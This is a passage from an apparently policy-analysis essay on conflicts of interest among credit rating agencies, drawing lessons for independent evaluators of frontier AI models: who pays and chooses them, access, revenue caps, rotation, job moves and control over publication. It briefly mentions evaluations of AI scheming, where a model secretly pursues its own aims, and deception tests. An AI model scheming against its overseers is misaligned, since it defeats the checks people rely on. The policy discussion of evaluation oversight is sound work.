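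The researchers used Moody's as a benchmark to rule out changes that affected all bond ratings. The rise also occurred only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the bond probably brought higher fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the source of payment matters, but the average effect was modest and the evidence comes from one policy change at one agency.

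The effects on CDOs were much larger. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The agency exceeded its model's share in 84% of cases, and on average it rated an extra 12.1% of the deal AAA. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model shares, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. It made almost no adjustment to deals for which the model already supported a large AAA share.

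Griffin and Tang tested several good reasons an agency might have to depart from its model, including experienced managers and insurance against losses, but these did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades later. Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA layers would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards. These figures come from a 2009 draft, and the version published in 2012 reports the same pattern.

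A second comparison by the same economists, between two departments of a single agency, comes closer to showing a motive. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) found that the department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. CDOs that had benefited from the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

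Researchers have had more trouble separating leniency from shopping. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that, in CDOs backed by loans and similar assets, layers rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is consistent with issuers publishing the one favourable rating they could get. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, which shopping alone can't explain. The agencies also raised ratings above their models' results when a competitor had used more lenient assumptions, apparently because the threat of shopping had made them more lenient.

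Large clients may get the most lenient treatment. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found in 2012 that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, mortgage securities from large issuers paid higher yields than similarly rated ones from small issuers, and later lost more of their value. Investors seem to have suspected that the rating agencies were more lenient with large issuers.

### Does competition help?

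New competitors could expose an incumbent's mistakes or give clients somewhere else to go. Becker and Milbourn studied what happened to Moody's and S&P ratings as Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. They compared industries where Fitch grew by different amounts, using 19,630 company ratings from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, company ratings were 0.19 of a notch higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. The estimated effect on individual bonds was smaller, equivalent to about one bond in 17 moving up a notch.

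Ratings also became less informative. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings in industries where Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. They suggest that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, and therefore its reason to protect one. They doubt that issuers shopping for favourable ratings explains the result, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the bonds.

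Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to account for such differences, so it remains uncertain whether Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings.

Competition from an agency paid by investors, rather than by the companies it rates, seems to have improved S&P's credit ratings. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, which charged investors, began rating them too. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, the sample contained 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011. S&P's ratings became three times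 as responsive to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones covered a company, and investors reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

S&P seemed to respond only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own, so it was not simply copying its rival. Xia concludes that S&P worried more about its reputation when an independent rating could embarrass it. In the leniency calculation, a rival like Egan-Jones raises the probability of exposure. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and may have chosen those whose prospects were already changing. Xia used several methods to address this, but only an experiment could rule it out.

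### Private ratings for insurance companies

Recent evidence on inflated ratings comes from private credit, where investment funds and other non-bank lenders make loans that don't trade on public markets. American life insurers hold many such investments and often rely on private ratings to decide how much capital to hold against them. According to a Columbia Business School study reported by Private Equity Wire, insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion (1.5% of their bonds) in 2018 to $481 billion (12.2%) in 2025.

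Smaller, specialised agencies account for most of the growth in ratings of private securities. According to an International Monetary Fund report cited by Institutional Investor, they rated about 2,000 such securities in 2019 and about 7,000 in 2023, while the three big agencies rated roughly 1,000 in each year.

*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2021 reform of American life insurers' capital rules, which was meant to discourage them from buying riskier bonds for the extra yield. The insurers most exposed to the reform moved towards privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Private ratings were inflated, even in comparisons of bonds from the same issuer. Privately rated bonds also paid more than others with the same grade, which suggests that they were riskier. Investors may have wanted some of the extra yield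 because private bonds are harder to sell, but that would not explain the higher ratings. After adjusting for the inflated ratings, the paper finds that the reform achieved much less than it appeared to.

The Columbia study also found that privately rated bonds were more likely than public bonds with equivalent ratings to suffer credit impairments (losses in value because the borrower was in trouble), according to Rosanes in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. The researchers estimated that life insurers would have to hold about $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings were accurate. The study has not yet gone through peer review, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026).

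Kroll (KBRA), which issues many private ratings and has an interest in the result, replied a day after Bloomberg's report. Its *Private Credit* (2026), subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing", disputed the study's method and said the study overstated the danger. Private Equity Wire reports that Kroll nevertheless saw evidence of "pockets of regulatory sensitivity". The two sides disagree mostly about how large and widespread the problem is. The estimated capital shortfall is less than 1% of the privately rated holdings, so ratings can be too high on average without threatening most insurers.

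Private credit also shows that a buyer may want a lenient rating as much as a seller does, because an insurer can hold less capital against a higher-rated investment. Policyholders and insurance regulators need the rating to be accurate, but they don't choose the agency. Few people see the rating, so other analysts can't easily challenge it.

Buyers of AI could also prefer lenient evaluators. A hospital that needed an approved evaluation to install an AI system might want one that is easy to pass, especially if patients would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

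### The defence of issuer-paid ratings

Defenders of letting issuers pay for ratings argue that it gives agencies better information. A borrower that pays for a rating has a contract with the agency and a reason to share confidential forecasts and plans, while an agency that works for investors may have to rely on published accounts. If so, the higher ratings that followed S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 may have been more accurate.

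The accounting researcher Samuel Bonsall tested this idea in 2014. He compared issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings before and after agencies started charging issuers. He found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, its later profits tended to be higher. These agencies also became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier. Bonsall argued that his results gave a different explanation for the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues had found.

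Both explanations could be partly right, because an agency can learn more from its client and still bias its conclusions in the client's favour. Companies with weak published accounts may benefit most from explaining themselves privately, which could account for some of the higher ratings among riskier bonds. Better information is a less convincing explanation for the link with higher fees, and it fits the CDO evidence badly because the deals with the most generous adjustments performed worse.

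Ratings paid for by investors also involve conflicts of interest. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) found that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and that the association was stronger for the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants skewed their ratings towards the interests of a client with a position in the company. The bias was smaller when the company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating.

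Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with each of the big three agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate. They found neither payment arrangement reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often.

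Even if investor-paid ratings were better, they might not attract enough customers. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), some investors benefit from ratings that others have bought, which helps prevent the more accurate agencies from taking over the market. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that agencies inflate their ratings when issuers shop around for them, but argues that ending issuer payment would not by itself make ratings more accurate.

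The evidence against having issuers pay for their own ratings is stronger for complex securities, where rating agencies have a few large clients, than for ordinary corporate bonds. Frontier AI evaluation is more like the market for complex securities.

### Access as a form of payment

METR takes no fee for evaluating models, but it could still lose access to unreleased models by offending a developer. That access allows research that METR could not do elsewhere, and the research helps it attract staff and donations. Suppose a nonprofit expects $10 million from donors over several years, on the understanding that it will examine unreleased models. If an adverse report has a 30% chance of ending both its access and those donations, reporting honestly costs the nonprofit $3 million on average, the same as for an assessor with an equal risk of losing $10 million in fees.

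An evaluator that doesn't care about money may still care about keeping its access. Its staff may believe that their access protects the public, and that if a harsh report ended it, nobody would be there to notice a more dangerous problem next year. They could then soften a finding for the sake of safety. This temptation is hard to guard against because giving in to it feels responsible. It affects public bodies too. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' money, but it tests their models under voluntary agreements that the developers could decline to renew.

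A developer could put pressure on an evaluator without cutting it off, by granting fewer days of testing next time, supplying an older checkpoint or answering questions slowly. An evaluator that wants to be lenient can leave a sensitive question out of the scope or describe a worrying result as preliminary, without falsifying anything.

Access to a developer's models makes evaluations better, just as an issuer's confidential forecasts can make its credit rating more accurate. An evaluator that didn't depend on developers at all would often have much less to evaluate. The problem is that developers can withdraw access after an unwelcome report.

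### What is known about AI evaluators

Several people close to the work say that evaluators feel pressure from the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the state's two auditor laws, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

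Bauer-Kahan was relaying other people's remarks and did not name the evaluators or identify a finding that anyone had withheld. Her account agrees with what Rif Saurous of METR told state senators about "soft pressure", and with METR's disclosure that free access encourages a cordial relationship. Evaluators gain nothing by admitting to pressure, so their statements are fairly good evidence that they feel it, but the statements don't show whether it has changed any report.

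Brundage and colleagues explain why assessors might soften their judgements when the developer pays them. Developers take part voluntarily and can refuse future access, so an assessor may avoid conclusions that would damage the relationship. A developer that suffers a media backlash after one candid report also has reason to make the next assessor more discreet. Other auditors face similar incentives, but compulsory audits, standard terms and regulators give them some protection. The paper describes this risk but does not measure it.

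Some evaluators have published information that developers would probably have preferred to keep private. SecureBio, for example, disclosed how little time it had with Astra. Developers also have reasons to tolerate criticism, since praise from an evaluator that never criticises anyone is worth little, and dropping an evaluator after a bad report could look worse than the report itself. These reasons make an evaluator less likely to lose a client for being honest. But outsiders see only the critical findings that evaluators publish, and cannot tell how many they left out.

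It is even harder to tell whether AI developers shop for evaluators. They usually hire different evaluators to examine different risks, so they seldom have two reports on the same question to choose between. But a developer could talk to several evaluators and pick the one with the mildest methods, or drop a question when an early result looked bad. If the contract were confidential, outsiders would see neither choice. Tests for deception probably leave more room for shopping than counts of completed hacking tasks, because evaluators are more likely to disagree about deception tests.

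According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling on developers to work with several evaluation groups, give all of them the access that safety employees have, and let them keep full editorial control. Their proposal addresses part of the problem. If every group published its findings, the additional opinions would make leniency easier to spot, much as Egan-Jones's ratings apparently did for S&P's. But if the developer decided which reports to release, each additional evaluator would give it another chance of getting a favourable report.

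A larger market for evaluation might not help by itself either. Becker and Milbourn mention research that found benefits from competition among analysts who forecast company results for investors. Those analysts receive no payment from the companies they cover, and the actual results soon show whose forecasts were right. AI evaluators have neither advantage when a developer hires them to judge whether a model might one day cause a catastrophe.

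No published study appears to have measured how much fees or access affect AI evaluators' findings. Comparing existing reports would not isolate the effect, because evaluators that depend on developers tend to get better access and ask different questions. Researchers would need to give evaluators the same model and the same access, then randomly tell some that the developer will decide on their next contract and the others that an independent body will. If the researchers planted a known fault in the model, they could see which group was more accurate as well as which was more critical. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat have taken part in a randomised trial of this kind.

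## Conflict rules inside the evaluation firm

Regulators have mostly let issuers keep paying credit rating agencies, but have tried to limit how much those payments influence ratings. The SEC's Rule 17g-5 divides conflicts of interest into two lists. An agency may have a conflict on the first list, such as being paid by the issuer, if it discloses the conflict and has procedures to manage it. It may not issue a rating if it has a conflict on the second list, such as owning shares in the company being rated.

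California's AB 1405, in the enacted text that CalMatters publishes, requires an auditor to refuse a covered audit if a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not count as such an interest. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the developer, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Since the developer has to hire the auditors, the phrase can't rule out every payment, and the Attorney General or a court may have to decide how much a developer can pay them.

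Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. Eight organisations, among them METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues explain that its voluntary standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer, but they want stricter rules, including limits on shareholdings and waiting periods between jobs. Several of them work for evaluators that would have to follow these rules, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in how lawmakers solve it.

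### Keeping sales away from analysis

An analyst trying to win a client has a reason to hint at a good rating. Rule 17g-5 has long prohibited analysts from negotiating fees. Since June 2015 it has also barred anyone who helps decide ratings or write methods from taking part in sales or marketing.

The SEC has enforced this rule. In 2020 Morningstar's former rating agency paid $3.5 million to settle charges that its analysts had contacted prospective clients and offered them indicative ratings. In 2022 Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty, and its founder Sean Egan paid $300,000, partly because he had helped rate a client while negotiating for its business. No published study appears to isolate the rule's effect on ratings. The rule probably has limits, since an analyst can know that a client is valuable without attending a sales meeting.

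Neither AB 1405 nor the public summaries of SB 315 mention such a separation. It would be awkward for a firm of METR's size, where the people who know enough to negotiate access to a model are likely to be the ones who will test it. Rule 17g-5 lets the SEC exempt small rating agencies from part of the requirement for this reason. An AI authority could let the lead evaluator argue for the access a test needs while a colleague negotiates the fee and any later work. The colleague should also negotiate access to the developer's next model, which may matter more to an evaluator than the fee.

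The way developers pay can also reduce the pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the report. They would forbid paying more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bounty on failures would encourage exaggeration.

### A cap on revenue from one client

Under Rule 17g-5, a credit rating agency may not rate a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. EU law is milder and requires an agency to name any client that provides more than 5%. Both rules address the risk that an agency will favor a large client for fear of losing it. Matthias Efing and Harald Hau found in 2015 that agencies gave better ratings to structured securities from issuers that brought them more business.

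The cap hardly affects S&P or Moody's, which have thousands of clients. It mostly restricts the small competitors that Congress wanted to encourage, because new agencies often start with only a few clients. The SEC temporarily exempted LACE Financial from the cap in 2008 and later exempted Kroll, which had bought LACE. In 2010 it penalised LACE for misrepresentations in its registration application and its request for the exemption. Egan-Jones's settlement in 2022 also covered a breach of the cap.

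AI evaluators would have even more trouble meeting the 10% limit on revenue from any one client. An evaluator with four equal clients earns 25% of its revenue from each. It would need ten equal clients to bring each down to 10%, or eleven under the SEC's wording, which also forbids exactly 10%. Four developers took part in METR's company-wide assessments in spring 2026, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions use benchmarks of 10% or 15%, and that the frontier market may be too small for evaluators to meet either.

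| Each client must stay below | Equal clients needed | Most that four equal developers could contribute in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue | 11 | Just under 40% |
| 15% | 7 | Just under 60% |
| 25% | 5 | Just under 100% |

The last column shows how mixed funding could help. If four developers each paid $1 million, an evaluator would need more than $6 million from elsewhere to keep each developer's share of its funding below 10%. It could test products for hospitals and banks, take government contracts or raise donations. Some money might also come from a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. Donations also create conflicts if the donor owns shares in a developer, so an evaluator should have to name its large donors as well as its large clients.

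A cap would also miss some important conflicts. Faculty's parent, Accenture, earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so Anthropic's payments for Faculty's work must be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, and its evaluation staff could depend heavily on this one client. An authority would have to apply the cap to the evaluation business separately and look at the parent's other dealings too.

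METR would pass any cap on payments from developers, because their support is in kind. METR's website lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those that have given it tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. A regulator could count the tokens at their normal price, but it couldn't put a price on access to an unreleased model.

A 10% cap would therefore do more harm than good at present. Authorities could start by requiring disclosure above 5%, as in the EU, and extra checks above a higher threshold. For example, an evaluator that earned over a quarter of its revenue from one developer might have to let a second evaluator review its report on that developer.

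### Advising the company under assessment

A credit rating agency that advises an issuer on how to get a better rating will later have to judge its own advice. It may also favor the issuer to keep the advisory fees. American and European rules both forbid agencies from advising the companies they rate on corporate structure, assets, debts or activities. The EU also forbids analysts from making recommendations about the design of structured securities.

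The best evidence on advisory fees comes from India, where data on credit rating agencies' other income are available. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker found in 2018 that companies that bought other services from an agency got higher ratings from it than from agencies that sold them only ratings. These companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Both effects grew with the amount paid. In a more famous case from accounting, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, and Andersen ended up auditing arrangements it had helped to design.

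A formal ban on advice may not stop clients from getting it. Before 2008, banks could use the credit rating agencies' own software to adjust a CDO until it reached the rating they wanted, without asking an analyst for a recommendation. A developer that has an evaluator's test questions could likewise adjust a model until it gets the result the developer wants.

AB 1405 forbids an auditor to evaluate anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the developer. This ban is narrower than the rating rules, because an auditor could still sell the developer advice on other matters unless the advice impaired its independence. The law also requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, how to fix each fault they find. If the developer adopts a recommended fix, the auditor may have to evaluate that fix a year later. Suggesting a fix probably doesn't amount to designing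 it, but a different person should review the result.

In AI safety research, assessing is hard to distinguish from helping. Goodfire will monitor and debug training for OpenAI and publish its findings, according to ITPro. If AB 1405 applied, Goodfire could not audit its own monitoring. Apollo Research's case is less clear. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages such behaviour. The earlier work gave Apollo useful knowledge, and testing a method is different from designing it. But Apollo might find it embarrassing to report that a method it had studied closely had failed.

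A workable rule would ban an evaluation firm from giving paid advice to a developer it is assessing. It would allow joint research with developers, since a complete ban would leave few competent evaluators, but the firm would have to list that research and assign staff who took no part in it to judge the systems involved.

### Shares in the assessed company

SEC Rule 17g-5 prohibits a credit rating agency from rating a company if the agency, the analyst or the person who approves the rating directly owns the company's securities. EU law also prohibits an agency from rating a company if the same investor holds 10% or more of both, and requires the agency to disclose any investor who holds 5% or more of both.

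Owners can influence ratings even if no analyst holds a share. Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou examined Moody's ratings from 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors were two of its large shareholders. They found in 2017 that Moody's rated companies connected with these two investors more favourably than its rivals did.

In AI, staff shareholdings are the more immediate problem. Many experts hold shares in frontier developers, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them all might leave too few evaluators. They would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly in the developer but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Evaluators may also own part of a developer indirectly, through an index fund or shares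 in another company that has invested in it.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), an early draft of AB 1405 banned auditors from having any financial interest in the developer apart from the audit fee. The enacted version bans only interests that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, and does not expressly mention individual staff's shares. A staff member with $500,000 in Anthropic shares could argue that they did not affect their judgement. Accountants doing these audits can instead follow their profession's code, which forbids audit team members from investing directly in the client. California's Government Operations Agency can adopt further independence standards and could extend this ban to all auditors. It could also add an ownership rule like the EU's, since venture investors may buy into both developers and commercial evaluators.

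### Rotating people and firms

EU law limits how long a credit rating analyst may work on one company. A lead analyst must stop after four years, other analysts after five and those who approve ratings after seven, and each must then wait two years before working on that company again. The rule is meant to stop analysts from growing too close to the managers they deal with. Fracassi, Petry and Tate found that analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they had covered a company, which gives the rule some support. The United States has no such rule for rating agencies.

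The EU also makes issuers change agencies, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities backed by other securitised debt. After four years, an agency must stop rating new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator. It can't resume for a period as long as the expired contract, up to four years. The European Commission had proposed rotation for most issuers who pay for ratings in 2011, but legislators narrowed the proposal. Few banks have sold re-securitisations since the financial crisis, so there is little evidence of the rule's effects.

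Changing evaluation firms reduces the reward for leniency. In the earlier invented example, an assessor with $10 million in future fees lost $3 million on average by being honest and $1.2 million by being lenient. If it had to give up the client soon and had only $4 million in fees left, it would also lose $1.2 million on average by being honest.

Rotating firms would have a smaller benefit for AI evaluators, because there are so few developers that an evaluator will want each one back as a client later. A new firm would also need time to learn the developer's systems. Apollo has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks, so neither is likely to become too close to the developer's staff yet. If these arrangements become permanent, it would make sense to rotate the embedded staff first and leave the firm in place. Two years might be a better limit than the EU's four, because embedded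 assessors, unlike credit analysts, spend every day with the employees of the company they assess.

### When an evaluator joins the developer

An analyst at a credit rating agency who hopes to work for a rated company has a reason to please it. American agencies must review their ratings of a company if it employs someone who took part in rating it during the previous year, and must revise a rating if they find that a conflict influenced it. They must also report many of these job changes to the SEC. EU agencies must review two years of a departing analyst's relevant work, and the analyst may not take a key management job at a rated company within six months of rating it.

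Two studies seem to disagree about how much harm these moves do. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts gave inflated ratings before they moved. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general optimism can't explain the result. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) studied analysts of structured securities and found that those whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues rating similar securities.

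Both can be right, because an analyst can impress employers through skill or through favours. A bank can judge an analyst's skill from ratings of other banks' deals, and it has no reason to be grateful if those ratings are inflated. The analyst is tempted to do favours when rating the future employer itself. Kempf's results also seem less reassuring for the small share of securities that the future employer had sold.

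AI evaluation looks more like the case that Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied. An evaluator who wants to join a frontier developer has only a few to choose from, and has probably assessed one of them. Skill still helps, since a developer may want to hire the person who found its worst security flaw. But a developer that admires a technical finding can easily resent a public conclusion that its safeguards are inadequate.

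AB 1405 forbids individuals to seek, discuss or accept a job with the developer during an audit, but they can do so the day after it ends. Legislators dropped a 12-month wait that was in earlier versions. The law also bars a developer's former employees, for 12 months, from auditing any subject in which they had material responsibility or participation. This could exclude the developer's critics as well as its friends. Tomek Korbak, for example, would probably have to wait a year before auditing the safety work he did at OpenAI, even though OpenAI dismissed him.

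Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for staff who move between evaluators and developers in either direction, with an exception where experts are scarce. A developer's recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question but could not lead the audit. A long ban on all evaluation staff joining developers would make it harder for nonprofits to recruit, because many researchers expect to move between the two during their careers. A paid ban of six months to a year for lead evaluators would address the most serious cases.

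For other staff, a review of past work would be less burdensome. The evaluator could repeat a sample of an employee's tests on a saved copy of the model and check whether any worrying results were left out of the final report. AB 1405 doesn't require such a review, but the records it requires auditors to keep would make one possible. The review should begin as soon as the employee reports job talks with the developer, because by the time they leave, the developer may have released the model and trained its successor.

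### Assessments that nobody sees

The rules on sales, shares and jobs do not stop a company from shopping among honest assessors for the most favorable result. The New York Attorney General tried to curb this practice in credit ratings in June 2008, when the three largest credit rating agencies agreed to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities whether or not they won the final contract, and to disclose which deals they had reviewed. Banks had almost stopped selling such securities by then, so the agreement had little effect.

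EU law requires credit rating agencies to disclose everything submitted to them for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if the issuer never contracts for a final one. Investors can then see that an agency reviewed a bond but did not issue a final rating. They can't see what rating it would have given, and the issuer may have stopped for an innocent reason, such as the price. In 2009 the SEC proposed requiring issuers to disclose preliminary ratings but never adopted the rule.

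AI evaluation has no public list of this kind. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers can't tell how many it hired or whether it has replaced them. AB 1405 requires the auditor to deliver its report to the developer, but does not require either of them to publish it or tell the state that the audit took place.

An AI authority could require evaluators to register each engagement when serious talks begin and to report if it ends early. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plan before testing starts and document later changes. This would also reveal when a developer dropped a question after an unfavorable early result. The authority could temporarily keep the names of unreleased models confidential. Evaluators should charge for preliminary work so that their pay doesn't depend on a favorable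 first impression.

Rule 17g-5 also tries to curb ratings shopping in structured finance. Since 2010, an agency that a bank hires to rate a structured security has had to tell other registered agencies about the deal on a password-protected website. The bank must promise to give those agencies the same information it gives the one it hired. Any of them could then publish an unsolicited rating and reveal that the hired agency had been lenient.

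Few agencies issued unsolicited ratings, which cost as much to produce as paid ones and bring in no revenue. An agency that uses the data for ten or more deals in a year must also rate at least a tenth of them, which is meant to stop it from collecting information without doing any work. In 2013 the EU instead required issuers of structured securities to hire two agencies. Xia's study of Egan-Jones suggests that a second agency's rating can improve the first agency's, but only if somebody pays for the second rating.

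Giving a second AI evaluator equal access would be harder than setting up a shared website. The second team would need to run the model, often with computing power and technical help from the developer. Each extra team is also another possible source of leaks. A less demanding option would be for the first evaluator to preserve its test records and the model checkpoint so that a second could repeat a random sample of the tests. If the first evaluator didn't know which tests would be repeated, it would have to do all of them carefully. Public or pooled funds should pay for the second evaluator, so that it has no reason to favor the developer.

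### Who controls publication

A developer that controls the final text doesn't need a lenient evaluator, because it can remove what it dislikes. Rating agencies seldom face this problem once they have contracted to issue a public rating. The publicly known terms on which AI evaluators may publish differ widely.

| Assessment | What the developer controlled | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
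| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | Disclose that OpenAI had this power |
| METR on four developers, spring 2026 | Each approved the use of its non-public evidence | Decide the rest of the text, and say whether redactions mattered |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Publish its own findings and disclose the terms |
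| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

The first arrangement gave OpenAI a veto over METR's report on the model. METR explained in the report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to review and approve the text because it contained sensitive information. Readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had changed anything.

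METR got better terms a few months later. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The published report says at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers who trust METR can therefore assume that the companies hid nothing decisive from the public version beyond those noted exceptions, but the statement can't cover evidence that the companies never showed METR.

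The unpaid review of the Hugging Face attack had similar terms, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Critics replied that if a company can redact a report and refuse the next request for access, it has editorial control, whatever the contract calls it. This goes too far, since removing a trade secret is different from rewriting a conclusion. But the critics are right that the investigators still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, even though they refused payment.

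These four cases suggest that terms improved within a year. But they involve only two evaluators, both well known enough to bargain, and a developer under heavy public pressure, so an unknown firm may still have to accept a veto.

Standard contract terms would help weaker evaluation firms most. Brundage and colleagues argue that such terms would also make it harder for developers to shop for an accommodating auditor, and report that the AI Evaluator Forum is recommending a common baseline for contracts. An evaluator that has adopted AEF-1 can tell a developer that it cannot accept weaker terms. But the developer can still go to an evaluator outside the Forum, so voluntary terms will work only if most of the competent evaluators adopt them.

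Illinois law gives auditors more protection than any of these contracts. State officials can read the full audit report, so they would see a finding even if the developer kept it from the public. But the developer publishes the summary and could word it in its own favor. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each evaluation produce a public statement with fixed sections on what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. The authority would receive everything. The developer could dispute a finding, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

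A law could turn these ideas into a fixed right to publish. For example, it could give a developer ten working days to identify trade secrets and security risks, and let a neutral expert settle any disagreement. The evaluator could then publish, and say how the redactions affected its conclusions. It might have to wait longer to describe an unfixed flaw that attackers could exploit. The evaluator should not be able to waive the right, or developers would ask for a waiver in every contract.

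Non-disclosure agreements would also need an exception for reports to regulators. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who tell the state that their own firm is breaking the audit law, but not those who want to report that a developer is hiding a dangerous model. The early version of the bill let auditors disclose confidential information in response to a regulator's official inquiry, but the enacted law does not. A court would probably refuse to enforce a contract that stopped someone from reporting a crime. But serious safety problems are often not crimes, so the law should expressly let evaluators report such problems to the authority that approved them as evaluators.

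## Taking the choice and payment of the evaluator away from the developer

Conflict-of-interest rules still let the developer decide which evaluator gets the work and how much it earns. A law could take away either decision or both. If the developer still chooses the evaluator, even one funded by donations can lose its next engagement over a report the developer dislikes. Selection by a public body may protect an evaluator fairly well from pressure by the developer, even if the developer pays the bill.

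| Who chooses | The assessed company pays | Someone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | Anthropic hires Accenture's Faculty | A developer admits METR, which relies on donations |
| Someone else | A financial regulator picks a reviewer and the bank pays | Researchers assign pollution auditors in India and pay them from research funds |

Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than where the money comes from. A developer that can't choose its evaluator can't shop for a lenient one, and the evaluator no longer risks losing future fees by writing a harsh report. Taking payment out of the developer's hands as well stops it from haggling over the fee, paying late or offering a bonus. A compulsory fund belongs in the right-hand column even if developers supply all its money, as long as no developer can cut its contribution after a bad report.

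### Senator Franken's rating board

Senator Al Franken tried to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers in May 2010, while the Senate was debating the Dodd-Frank Act. Under his amendment, a new Credit Rating Agency Board would have picked the agency for the first rating of each structured security from those qualified to rate that type. The board could have used a lottery or a rota and considered each agency's past accuracy, but not the issuer's preference. Investors' representatives would have held most of its seats. The issuer would still have paid the agency a reasonable fee, and could have bought extra ratings from any agency it liked.

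The Senate adopted the amendment by 64 votes to 35. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with section 939F of the final act, which required the SEC to study the idea first. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes the section as essentially requiring Franken's system unless the SEC found a better alternative. But the SEC had to act only as far as it judged a system necessary or appropriate, so it could decide to do nothing.

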